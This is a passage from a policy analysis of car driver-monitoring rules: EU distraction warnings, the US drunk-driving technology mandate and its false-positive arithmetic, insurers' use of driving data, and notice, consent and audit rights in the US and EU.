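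The evidence is limited because the study had only fourteen drivers, all using software that steered for them, which gives people more reason to look away. Tesla's reminders in that study also relied on the steering wheel, which a driver can nudge without looking up. A gaze-based system is harder to fool, so the EU warning should do better. It may still teach drivers to take many short glances instead of a few long ones. That could be an improvement, since long glances are more dangerous, but a fall in warnings would not necessarily mean an equal fall in distraction.

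### The American mandate

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which Congress passed in 2021, directs NHTSA to require technology in new passenger vehicles that can "prevent or limit" driving when it detects impairment, rather than only sound a warning. The section is also known as the HALT Drunk Driving Act, after the Abbas family, whom a drunk driver killed in a wrong-way crash in 2019. The technology must be passive, which NHTSA takes to mean that it works without the occupants doing anything. The ignition interlocks that American courts impose on convicted drunk drivers are not passive, because the driver has to blow into them.

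Congress allowed two ways of detecting impairment, alone or together:

- *Measuring alcohol.* A sensor in the cabin tests the air the driver breathes out, or the skin of a finger, for a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre.
- *Monitoring performance.* A camera or the car's own data, such as how much it swerves within its lane, shows whether the driver may be impaired.

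The choice affects drivers' privacy. An alcohol sensor can test for alcohol once at the start of a trip and then stop. Monitoring performance means observing the driver for the whole journey and inferring their condition, which could as easily be tiredness or illness as drunkenness.

NHTSA missed its legal deadline of 15 November 2024 to issue a final rule. The law lets the government take up to three more years if no standard would meet the general requirements for vehicle safety rules, and it requires yearly reports to Congress in the meantime. Dingell and Lujan (2025), two members of Congress who back the law, complained that the first report lacked the required timeline. The next report, NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), published in February, has a timeline section that gives no dates.

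The agency's main reason is that the technology does not exist yet. In 2024 it reported that a review of 331 detection technologies had found no commercial product that could identify alcohol impairment while a person was driving. A public-private research programme on breath and touch sensors, running since 2008, expected to have a breath sensor ready to license by the end of 2025. In February 2026 NHTSA wrote that the sensors were still not ready for cars sold to the public.

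Testing is difficult too. An American safety standard must be objective enough for a manufacturer to know in advance whether a car will pass. To test breath sensors, NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person exhaling, but it has no equivalent for cameras that infer drunkenness from a face. The EU got its rule sooner partly because the rule requires less and can be tested with only a stopwatch and a driver who looks at their knee.

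### Attempts to stop it in Congress

The mandate has survived several attempts to end it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to withhold its funding (Molina, 2026, *Killswitch Engage*). In April, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (Roy, 2026) proposed a single sentence repealing section 24220, and Burlison (2026) filed much the same text in the House transportation committee in May. Scott Perry's bill, the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, was still in committee in April (Dallas Express, 2026). *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'* (McGreevy, 2026) reported in July that Perry was pushing the bill again on grounds of privacy and cost.

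Opponents had more success in June, when the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 for another amendment to withhold the money. The amendment, from Republicans Michael Cloud and Celeste Maloy and Democrat Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, would let the transport secretary study the technology instead of writing a rule. The committee then passed the whole transport funding bill 34 to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026).

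That bill has not become law. Congress instead passed a stopgap that funds the government until 11 December 2026, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026). NACo's *Senate Appropriations Committee releases all twelve appropriations bills* (2026) reports that the Senate's versions of the 2027 funding bills were still drafts in mid-November. So in early December NHTSA was still required to write a rule but had not done so, and the ban on funding that work had no force. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a critical column from late October, points out that NHTSA had not even formally proposed a rule.

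Supporters have tried to get around the delay. The *DRIVE to HALT Drunk Driving Act* (2025), a bill from Debbie Dingell, would impose duties on carmakers until NHTSA's rule takes effect.

### What 99.9 per cent accuracy would mean

In its February report, NHTSA says Americans make 227 billion driving trips a year and cites a government estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. It warns that even a system that is 99.9 per cent accurate could make "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes a year, by stopping sober drivers or failing to stop drunk ones.

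Plain multiplication gives a larger number. Suppose that each episode is one trip, and that the system is right 99.9 per cent of the time about sober and impaired drivers alike:

1. Sober trips number 227 billion minus 127 million, or about 226.9 billion.
2. The system wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them, which is about 227 million false positives a year, or some 620,000 a day.
3. It correctly flags 99.9 per cent of the 127 million impaired trips, or about 126.9 million, and misses about 127,000.
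4. Of the 354 million trips it flags, 126.9 million involve an impaired driver, which is 36 per cent.

Nearly two out of three drivers the car stopped would be sober. Only about one trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver, so even if the car caught nearly all of them, a tiny error rate among sober drivers would produce more false stops than correct ones. Someone who makes 1,000 trips a year, or two to three a day, could expect one false stop a year.

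| Accuracy | Sober trips flagged per year | Impaired trips missed per year | Flagged drivers who are impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.3 billion | 1.3 million | 5% |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 127,000 | 36% |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 13,000 | 85% |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 1,300 | 98% |

NHTSA's range of millions to tens of millions matches the bottom two rows, which assume a tenth and a hundredth of the error rate in the agency's own example. NHTSA does not explain how it calculated the range. It may have been considering the years when only a minority of cars would have the equipment, since a 0.1 per cent error rate gives tens of millions if the systems judge fewer than 100 billion trips.

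The calculation is also rough because the figures for trips and for impaired driving come from different surveys. If each episode of impaired driving involved two trips, the share of flagged drivers who are impaired would rise to about 53 per cent. Errors also depend on how much a driver has drunk, which a single accuracy figure ignores. Most sober drivers have drunk nothing, and a breath sensor is much less likely to misread zero as 0.08 than to misread 0.07 as 0.08. A good breath sensor might therefore stop far fewer people than the table suggests. Many of those it stopped would have been drinking a little, since NHTSA describes the error rate "around the legal limit" as unacceptably high.

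A car could also take a second reading before acting. If the errors in the two readings were unrelated, it would wrongly flag only one sober trip in a million, or about 227,000 a year. But whatever caused the first error, such as mouthwash or a drooping eyelid, would often cause the second too. The errors would then fall repeatedly on the same people. The car might refuse to start every week for a driver with an eye condition, while most other drivers never had a problem.

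A mistake matters more here than under the EU rule, because the car would do more than warn the driver. Even a refusal to start could strand someone who has to reach a hospital. If the system classifies the driver as drunk during a journey, the car has no obviously safe response. NHTSA's 2024 report noted that another vehicle could hit a car that stops in its lane, and that stopping could leave an impaired person alone somewhere unfamiliar.

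### Lives saved and the "kill switch"

The American mandate could prevent many deaths. In 2023, crashes involving at least one driver over the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people, about 30 per cent of all American road deaths. IIHS estimates that fitting the technology to all new vehicles could save more than 10,000 lives a year. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the campaign group that did most to get the law passed, relies on this figure, and MADD (2026) specifies that it applies when the law is fully in force.

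The estimate is close to the maximum possible. Saving 10,000 people would mean preventing about 80 per cent of those deaths, which would require almost every car on the road to have a system that almost never misses. Since only new cars would have it, that would take many years.

Even so, supporters will tolerate many errors because the lives saved are worth so much. NHTSA values each life saved at about $14.1 million, so saving 10,000 lives a year is worth $141 billion, or about $620 for each of the 227 million false stops in the 99.9 per cent example. If a false stop meant a taxi fare and an hour's delay, the mandate would comfortably pass this test. But the test weighs the sum of small losses to sober people against deaths that others escape, and it leaves out the rare false stop that puts someone in danger. Ben-Shahar, who asks how many deaths an objection to tracking is worth, would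 probably accept the trade, but a sober driver whom the car stops every week might not.

Opponents use the phrase "kill switch" for two different arguments, one of which is about government control. Moran (2026) reports in *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision* that Andy Harris, who chairs the conservative House Freedom Caucus, called it dystopian for the federal government to control people's cars. This misdescribes the law, which provides for the car to act on its own sensors and gives officials no remote switch. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, says the social media claims about government shutdowns are untrue.

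The other argument, about data, is harder to answer. Cloud told Moran that he did not want every driver to become "a node for data gathering". MADD replies that the law does not authorise anyone to collect, store, sell or share driver data, or to track vehicles, and that NHTSA has promised to treat privacy as critical. House Democrats also stressed that the systems under development do not record location or sensitive personal data, according to CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles*.

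GM did not need a law to authorise its sales of driving data to LexisNexis and Verisk, because no rule prohibited them. Section 24220 would not stop a carmaker from making similar sales, since its definition of the technology does not limit what the car may keep or whom the maker may tell. The EU forbids the sale of distraction data, while the American law does not mention it. NHTSA could fill this gap in its rule, and it lists privacy among the questions it still has to settle.

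Ending the mandate would not create the missing limits on monitoring either. NHTSA finds camera-based monitoring increasingly common in cars with driver-assistance features, and by 2030 IIHS will require features that address impaired driving for its top safety award, which carmakers want. If opponents block funding for the rule, American drivers may still get the cameras, but without a federal standard that could have limited them. Opponents who care mainly about surveillance would do better to amend the mandate, and MADD has said it would work with them on that.

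Massie asked how a driver whose car shuts down will "appeal your roadside conviction" (quoted in Tennant 2026). Strict privacy rules make an appeal harder. If the car deletes its readings at once, as the EU requires of distraction systems, a sober driver who missed a shift has no reading to show an employer or a court. In the EU this hardly matters, because a mistaken beep does no harm. For a system that can stop the car, a better design might store the reading inside the car, where only the driver can retrieve it.

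### How truckers' logs became a management tool

Since December 2017, US law has required most long-haul truckers to record their driving hours with an electronic device connected to the engine. The devices replaced paper logs, which were easy to falsify.

Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller (2021) studied the results in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*. Most of the largest trucking companies already had such devices, so the researchers could compare them with small companies that the rule forced to install them. The small companies then broke the hours rules much less often, but their crashes did not fall, and inspectors caught their drivers speeding and driving unsafely more often. This is probably because drivers who could no longer understate their hours in paper logs tried to cover the same distance in less time.

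The monitoring changed the behaviour it measured, but speeding, which it did not measure, increased. The truckers resemble the driver who learns to look up every three seconds, but they have more at stake because their income depends on the miles they drive. Crashes are rare, so the study could have missed a modest safety gain among small companies, but a large gain is hard to reconcile with the rise in speeding.

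Karen Levy's fieldwork describes the supervision that companies added to these devices. Companies could follow a truck's location, fuel use and hard braking. A dispatcher could see that a driver had hours left and press them to keep going, and this record made it harder for drivers to refuse by saying they were tired. Levy also found drivers resisting. Some displayed a sticker announcing an electronic log in a truck that had none, hoping inspectors would wave it through.

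Congress anticipated part of this problem. The statute limits what federal enforcers may do with the logs, and regulators forbid companies to use the devices to push drivers into breaking the hours rules. Companies can otherwise use the same equipment to manage drivers closely. The limits largely left out employers, even though they had far more use for the data than the government, which needed it for little beyond enforcement.

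Unlike trucks, family cars have no dispatcher watching the screen. But the lesson from trucks still applies to anyone who stands to gain from the data, which for a private driver means the carmaker and the insurer. The EU's ban on third-party access deals with insurers directly. It works less well on carmakers, which design the closed loop and have the easiest access to the data inside it.

### Can outsiders check a closed loop?

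The EU's limits depend on being able to check whether carmakers comply with them. The laboratory must confirm that the system meets all the technical requirements, including the closed loop, but the European Commission prescribes no method for checking the closed loop. The spot check measures gazes and warnings. Manufacturers must hand over documents describing when the system switches on, what inputs it uses, how it measures distraction and how it warns the driver, but these documents are not required to cover what the system stores, how long it keeps it or whether anything leaves the vehicle.

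The public cannot read the documents either. The list of inputs goes only to the approval authority or the laboratory, and the laboratory may not pass the list of secondary measurements even to the authority. These rules protect the manufacturer's trade secrets, but a privacy group that doubted a system was a closed loop would have to examine the car without the documents.

Outside testing can catch a leak but can't prove that there is none. A researcher could record the signals a car sends over the mobile network, but carmakers normally encrypt them, so the recording would show when the car sent data and how much, but not what the data was. GM's cars stored hard-braking events and sent them when the driver switched off the engine, so a researcher who recorded only during the journey would have missed them. A car that sends nothing today could also start sending data after a software update.

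European data protection law lets car owners ask the carmaker what data it holds about them. This depends on the carmaker answering honestly and completely. When California's privacy agency asked GM a similar question in 2023, GM left out the two companies that supplied data to insurers.

Inspection with access to the vehicle's design would do much better. If the chip that processes the camera image has no connection to the car's modem and sends the rest of the car only a signal to warn the driver, an engineer can confirm this from the wiring and the chip's software. A design in which images pass through the same computer that runs navigation and the mobile connection is much harder to vouch for, because only software that the carmaker can rewrite keeps the images in a closed loop.

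The EU rule already provides one way to catch later changes. Periodic roadworthiness tests are to check the integrity of the system's software through an electronic connection, where the vehicle allows it. An inspector could confirm that a five-year-old car still runs the version the authority approved. The check would not show what that version does with the data, so it is useful only if someone examined the software properly at the start.

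A test of data flows would cost little compared with the rest of type approval. A laboratory could drive the car through the existing 14 gazes, switch off the engine, and compare the data the modem sent with the data it sent after an identical drive by an attentive driver. The manufacturer would have to give the laboratory the means to decrypt the traffic. The European Commission is due to adopt requirements by July 2027 that are meant to extend the system to cognitive distraction and body movement, so cars will infer more about their drivers. Those requirements could include a test of data flows.

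## Do notices and consent rules make monitoring contestable?

A closed loop is meant to keep drivers' data from reaching an insurer. Where data may be shared, lawmakers mostly rely on telling people about it and letting them object. This helps only if it gives people *contestability*, the practical ability to learn of a decision, challenge it and have it changed.

Stewart lists five points where a challenge can fail. People may not know why a company made its decision. They may know the reason but lack the evidence to test it, or have nowhere to take their evidence. The body that hears them may have no clear standards, or they may win and see nothing corrected. In Stewart's 168 disputes, lack of evidence was the main obstacle in about three-quarters, and not knowing the reason in only 7 per cent. The 7 per cent figure is probably too low, because people who never learn of a hidden score do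 not sue over it.

### An unexplained increase in the United States

Suppose a driver, Rosa, sees her six-month car insurance premium rise from $632 to $695 at renewal. She does not know that the insurer bought a report on her driving, or that the report includes her teenage son's trips.

The adverse action notice is the only step Rosa does not have to start herself. The insurer owes her one even if the report "played only a small part" in its decision, according to FTC guidance for insurers. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the notice must identify the agency that supplied the report and state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. It must also tell her that she can dispute errors and has 60 days to ask for a free copy of the report.

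The insurer does not have to give its reasons, though it may, as FTC staff member Ronald Isaac confirmed in an informal letter. Rosa might learn that LexisNexis supplied a report without learning that the report was about her driving. LexisNexis also sells insurers claims histories, so she could easily assume that an old claim was to blame. The insurer must disclose a credit score if it used one, but that rule does not cover driving scores. It can give the whole notice by phone.

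If Rosa asks for the report, she may receive hundreds of pages of trips with nothing linking them to the extra $63. To dispute the report, she must work out which trips were her son's. The agency then usually has 30 days to check and will normally ask the carmaker, which has records of the car's trips but not of who was driving.

Disputes can succeed. In a 2012 FTC study, 1,001 people checked their credit reports with a researcher's help, and about four in five of those who disputed an entry got their report changed in some way. Rosa would not have that help. Even if she won, the federal law would not require her insurer to recalculate her premium, which is the last of Stewart's five failures.

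### Notices that never arrive

In *Safeco Ins. Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court limited which first-time insurance buyers receive a notice. A new customer has no earlier price, so the Court had to decide what counted as an "increase". It compared the quoted price with the price the company would have offered without the customer's credit score. Geico had quoted Ajene Edo the same price he would have received if it had ignored his credit history, so it owed him no notice, as the Ninth Circuit noted when it applied the ruling in *Edo v. GEICO General Ins* (2008). A better credit record might still have earned him a lower price.

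The same rule could hide an error in a driving report. Suppose an insurer charges new customers $550 every six months if their driving report is good, $632 if it is average or missing, and $715 if it is bad. Rosa's own driving is good, but her report is average because it includes her son's trips. She pays $632, which is $82 more than she would without the error, but she gets no notice because someone with no report would pay the same.

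Justice John Paul Stevens objected to this part of the ruling. According to Yost, an Associated Press reporter, he found it hard to believe that Congress meant to let a "neutral" score "keep many if not most consumers from ever hearing" that their credit reports cost them money. Existing customers have more protection, because the insurer can compare the new price with the old one. In another informal letter, FTC staff said that refusing an existing customer a discount because of a consumer report also counts as a price increase.

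A different rule applies to data shared within a corporate group. An insurer that acts on information from a sister company must tell the customer, and must disclose the nature of the information if the customer asks in writing within 60 days. The rule does not cover information solely about the sister company's own "transactions or experiences" with the customer.

A driver who discovers that her insurer should have sent her a notice cannot sue over it. Since 2003, only government agencies have been able to enforce the notice rules, and the FTC can seek up to $4,983 per violation. But an agency is unlikely to hear about a missing notice from the person who did not receive it.

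Some insurers also play down the notices they send. On a help page, the American car insurer Clearcover advises its agents to tell people who asked for a quote but did not buy a policy that they "can disregard our notice". Some of those people may have gone elsewhere because the quote was high, and an error in their report could raise the next insurer's quote too.

### Access and explanation in Europe

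European law requires more disclosure at the start. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that obtains someone's data from another company must normally inform that person within a month, including about any automated decision-making. In principle, a driver in Vienna should be told without having to suspect anything first, but the information often arrives in a privacy notice, and few people will connect it with an insurance premium months later.

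She can also ask a company for her data under Article 15. If the company makes decisions about her by software alone, she can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them under a contract or with consent, she can ask for a human to review the result. But scoring companies used to argue that the rules on automated decisions didn't apply to them because they made no decisions.

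The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with that argument in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions. The referring German court saw that nobody might have to explain the refusal, since SCHUFA did not make it and the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

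The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the client "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA's scores met this test because banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. A driving score that changes a premium by a few per cent, alongside a dozen other factors, might not. The insurer may still be making an automated decision when its software calculates the price, but the driver would have to show that the price difference affects her significantly. The ruling therefore gives more help to drivers who are refused cover because of a score than to those who are overcharged by small amounts, which are harder to notice.

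In the second case, a mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor risk. In its ruling, summarised in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used and how. The company cannot meet this duty by just giving her an algorithm, because she could not understand it. It may be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result.

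For Rosa, such an explanation might read: "Without trips made after school hours, your premium would have been $632." It would point her to her son's driving without revealing a formula. But the company would choose which variation to show her, whereas Stewart wants the affected person to choose. A company could meet the standard with an example about mileage and never mention her son's trips.

CK's case also shows why explanations need checking. According to the judgment on BAILII, the score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to her indicated very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. An expert advised the Austrian court that CK would need the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not make these disclosures a minimum requirement. If a company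 claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

This gives the customer a right to an explanation but leaves much of the evidence with officials. It is a sensible way to protect real secrets, but CK's case was slow. An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019, and the city of Vienna then declined to enforce the decision because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, though the company had provided nothing new. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the Austrian court. CK's experience supports the advice of Pi and colleagues that people who challenge AI systems should treat getting a decision carried out as a separate stage that needs continued pressure.

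| Right | Who starts it | What the driver must already know or suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse action notice (US) | The insurer | Nothing, but the notice may never come |
| Copy of the file (US) | The driver | Which company holds a file |
| Dispute (US) | The driver | Which entries are wrong |
| Access to data (EU) | The driver | Which company holds the data |
| Explanation (EU) | The driver | That software made the decision |
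| Human review and challenge (EU) | The driver | That software made the decision, and why it may be wrong |

A driver who suspects nothing is likely to use only the first of these rights, and only if the insurer sends the notice.

### Newer rules

Several newer laws promise to tell people about automated decisions, but most would not help Rosa.

California's rules on automated decision-making apply from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). A business must notify people before it uses such technology for a significant decision. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the notice must cover the kinds of personal data that affect the result, how the business uses the result, the right to opt out or appeal to a human reviewer,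 and what happens to people who opt out. This is far more than an American insurer has to tell Rosa.

The rules cover decisions on employment, finance, housing and education, among others, but not motor insurance. They also apply only if the technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human judgement, as the National Law Review reports. A business can avoid them by having a person review the output, weigh it with other information and hold the authority to change the decision, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. A business whose reviewers overturn almost nothing therefore avoids giving notice, even though the software makes the decisions in practice.

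California's regulators are reconsidering how notices work. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) for 5 and 6 November lists a session on the problems with notices and privacy rights, along with staff recommendations for new rules on notices and on making rights easier to use.

Colorado replaced its AI Act before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, is narrower and starts on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

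Since November 2025, New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has required businesses that set individual prices from personal data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", in capitals. Customers who see it learn of the practice when they pay, even if they had not suspected it, but they do not learn which data the business used or what anyone else paid. The Act also exempts insurers, so a motor policy priced this way need not carry the notice.

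The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets people who own or lease a connected car obtain the data it generates for free and have it sent to someone else. A driver can use this right without knowing who scored her, because she knows who made her car. She could then compare the car's records with an insurer's report. But the Act does not cover information that a company derives from the data, such as a driving score. It also makes it easy for insurers to get the data, since they can offer a discount to customers who ask the carmaker to send it.

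The EU's AI Act will require organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make decisions about them, and will give people a right to an explanation. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for such systems to December 2027 at the latest. The delay would not affect Rosa, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not motor insurance.

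### Do people read notices and act on them?

Most people do not read the terms they accept. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 households on the sites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98 per cent missed clauses in the terms of service that let the network share their data with employers and the National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment. The students had little to lose, so they may have been more careless than someone buying a car. But GM's customers were at a dealership with a salesperson waiting, which also does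 little to encourage careful reading.

The way a company asks for consent also affects whether people give it. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues varied the cookie notices that 40 volunteers saw while browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, a large effect for a small experiment, though no one's view of tracking had changed. GM's use of one pair of buttons for both Smart Driver and car-health warnings worked in a similar way.

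Far fewer people agree to be monitored when they are asked clearly than are monitored when enrolment is the default. Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and sites. A year later the analytics company Flurry estimated that about a quarter of users agreed. Insurers' driving programmes also attract only a minority when they are offered openly, even with a discount. Take-up ranges from about 13 per cent of policies in Maryland to about 40 per cent of new customers in Soleymanian and colleagues' study. GM sold data on millions of drivers without ever plainly asking them. If it had asked, many would probably have refused or wanted something in return.

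Some notices can still be useful despite these figures. The adverse action notices that alerted some GM drivers arrived just after they had lost money, and named a company to call. That is a better time to inform people than when they are buying a car. We cannot tell from the known cases how many other drivers threw the notice away.

### The argument for secrecy

Companies usually justify keeping scoring methods private by saying that people who know the rules will manipulate them and that competitors will copy the methods. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that both reasons justify much less secrecy than companies claim.

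They define gaming as behaviour that makes people appear to deserve a better decision than they do. A disclosure seriously increases that risk only if four conditions all hold:

1. The things the system measures are loose enough stand-ins for what the decision-maker cares about.
2. The disclosure concerns something people can change.
3. Changing it is worth the cost to them.
4. The change improves the result without improving what the result is supposed to measure.

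The last condition matters most for driving. If an insurer publishes its rule on hard braking, customers may leave more space behind the car in front. They would then raise their scores by driving more safely, which is what the insurer says it wants.

| Response to a published rule | Does the score improve? | Does the driver become safer? | Is it gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving more space and braking gently | Yes | Yes | No |
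| Setting off at 10:40 p.m. to get home before an 11 p.m. penalty starts | Yes | Hardly | Yes, but harmless |
| Rolling through a stop sign to avoid a hard brake | Yes | No, the risk rises | Yes |
| Leaving the phone at home when the insurer's app does the recording | Yes | No | Yes |

Insurers can prevent some of this gaming by measuring better, for example by recording missed stop signs or unexplained gaps in mileage. Gaming is harder to prevent when the measured habit is only a symptom. If people brake hard because their attention wanders, someone who learns to brake gently without watching the road more closely will get a better score and may be more dangerous. The best evidence against this worry comes from Jin and Vasserman's study, where drivers were told which habits counted but not the formula, and made fewer claims while monitored rather than merely earning better scores. Whether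 publishing the exact weights would lead more drivers to game the score is untested, so the evidence supports publishing the list of habits more strongly than publishing the weights.

Drivers also cannot use most of what Rosa needs to know to game the score. This includes a list of the trips in her file, the name of the company that supplied it, and her price without the score.

The second reason, trade secrecy, is meant to reward invention. A company that spends money on a better scoring method may not recover it if rivals can copy the method immediately. Cofone and Strandburg accept this in some commercial cases, but point out that trade-secret law normally lets competitors work out a secret by examining the product. Competitors can't examine a hidden scoring system, so its secrecy may last much longer than the investment justifies. Companies may also recover their costs in other ways,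 such as being first to market.

Motor insurance offers some evidence that companies can disclose how they score people and stay in business. Tesla publishes its complete Safety Score formula and still sells insurance. A rival could copy the formula quickly, but not the driving data behind it. Jin and Vasserman's warning about forced data sharing does not apply to telling a driver how the insurer scored her, because that does not give rivals a pool of monitoring data.

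Cofone and Strandburg's main argument is that companies have their own reasons for wanting secrecy. They treat organisations that make important decisions about people as, to varying degrees, agents of the public. This creates what economists call a *principal-agent problem*, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has different interests, like an estate agent who prefers a quick sale to a good price. Secrecy can protect a good method, but it can also hide a careless or self-serving one, and outsiders cannot tell which. For example, people can criticise Tesla's generous scoring of miles driven with its own assistance software only because Tesla published that rule.

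A private insurer could object that it answers to its shareholders and customers, not the public, but that objection is weaker when the law requires most drivers to buy its product. Cofone and Strandburg propose giving different audiences different information, rather than publishing everything, and requiring companies to disclose more when their errors fall unevenly on different groups. An insurer might tell Rosa which habits and trips raised her price, while only a regulator or court sees the weights, much as the Court of Justice decided in CK's case. Finding uneven errors, however, requires the records of many drivers, and no individual right gives access to those.

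### What would show that a consent rule works

People drop out at each step in a system of individual rights, and the losses multiply. Suppose 1,000 drivers overpay because their files contain someone else's trips, and 600 of them receive a notice. If a third of those read it, a quarter of the readers request the file, and half of those spot the error, 25 people can dispute it. If four in five succeed, as in the FTC's credit study, 20 get the file corrected, and some of those still pay the old price. Apart from the FTC figure, these rates are invented, but insurers and agencies could measure the real ones from their own records.

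Disclosure alone can help attentive customers correct their files and give journalists and lawyers a first lead. It can also make drivers safer if it tells them which habits affect the price. But it is unlikely to get refunds for most people who were overcharged.

Consent has a different job, which is to stop unwanted monitoring before it begins, and a high or low rate of agreement does not show whether it has done so. Drivers may refuse a programme they would have liked because the screen frightened them, or accept one they would hate because the screen was dull. Better tests would be these:

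- **Understanding.** A month after sign-up, most people who agreed can say who receives their driving data and whether it can raise their premium.
- **Design.** Changing the order or colour of the buttons barely changes how many people agree. A shift of 22 points, as in the cookie experiment, would mean that the screen was making the choice.
- **Attention.** When researchers insert an absurd clause into a test version, most people refuse it.
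- **Refusal.** People who decline keep the same service and pay no more than they would have paid if the programme did not exist.
- **Regret.** Few people withdraw when they first see what the data did to their price.

GM will have to run something close to this experiment, because the FTC now requires it to get consent through a separate, plainly worded request before it collects driving data. GM could publish how many owners agree under the new screens and how many were enrolled under the old ones. If the number fell sharply, the difference would be the best available estimate of how many drivers GM had monitored without meaningful consent.

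## Do audits find what individuals cannot?

Rights to notices and files help drivers who already suspect something. An auditor can investigate without a driver's suspicion by comparing thousands of people's results or following data from one company to the next. How much an audit finds depends on who does it and which records they can get.

### Who audits, and what they can see

A company can examine every part of its own system, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has done so. GM, for example, could not find the risk assessment that its policies required before it sold driving data.

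An outside auditor paid by the company sees what the company gives it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York City's audit law leaves the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists restricted access to data as a frequent obstacle, along with disagreement over who counts as a legitimate auditor.

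A regulator can find out more by demanding documents than by simply asking questions. GM left LexisNexis and Verisk out of its answer to California's privacy agency, but state investigators later established that GM had sold data to both.

Researchers working without a company's permission see only what the public sees, but they can run tests. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), researchers gave AI models applications for teaching jobs, changed details that suggest race or sex, such as the name, and compared the ratings. Researchers can't test a driving score this way because they can't submit an invented driving record to LexisNexis. The nearest equivalent is to ask several hundred drivers to request their files and then pool them. Anyone could have tried this with GM owners before March 2024 if they had known which company to ask.

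| Auditor | Finding a hidden use of data | Finding a biased result |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Knows about it already, but has little reason to report it | Can measure it, if it holds data on the groups affected |
| A firm the company pays | Only if the company asks it to look | Can measure it in the data the company supplies |
| A regulator | Can demand contracts, payments and transfer logs | Can demand scores and outcomes, if it has the staff |
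| Researchers without permission | Can find traces, such as files that volunteers request | Can test from outside, if the system accepts invented cases |

To find a biased result, an auditor needs many people's scores, the groups those people belong to and, for insurance, their later claims. To find a hidden use of data, the auditor instead needs to know where the data came from and where they went. An auditor who tested LexisNexis's driver ratings for bias could have found none without noticing that many of the drivers had never knowingly agreed to the recording.

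### New York's duty to audit hiring software

The best-studied legal duty to audit scoring software covers hiring and promotion. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), enforced since July 2023, bars employers from screening people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

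The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's worked example, software advances 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 per cent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 per cent). The impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. American enforcement agencies use a rule of thumb, the *four-fifths rule*, under which a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without breaking this law, though it may break others.

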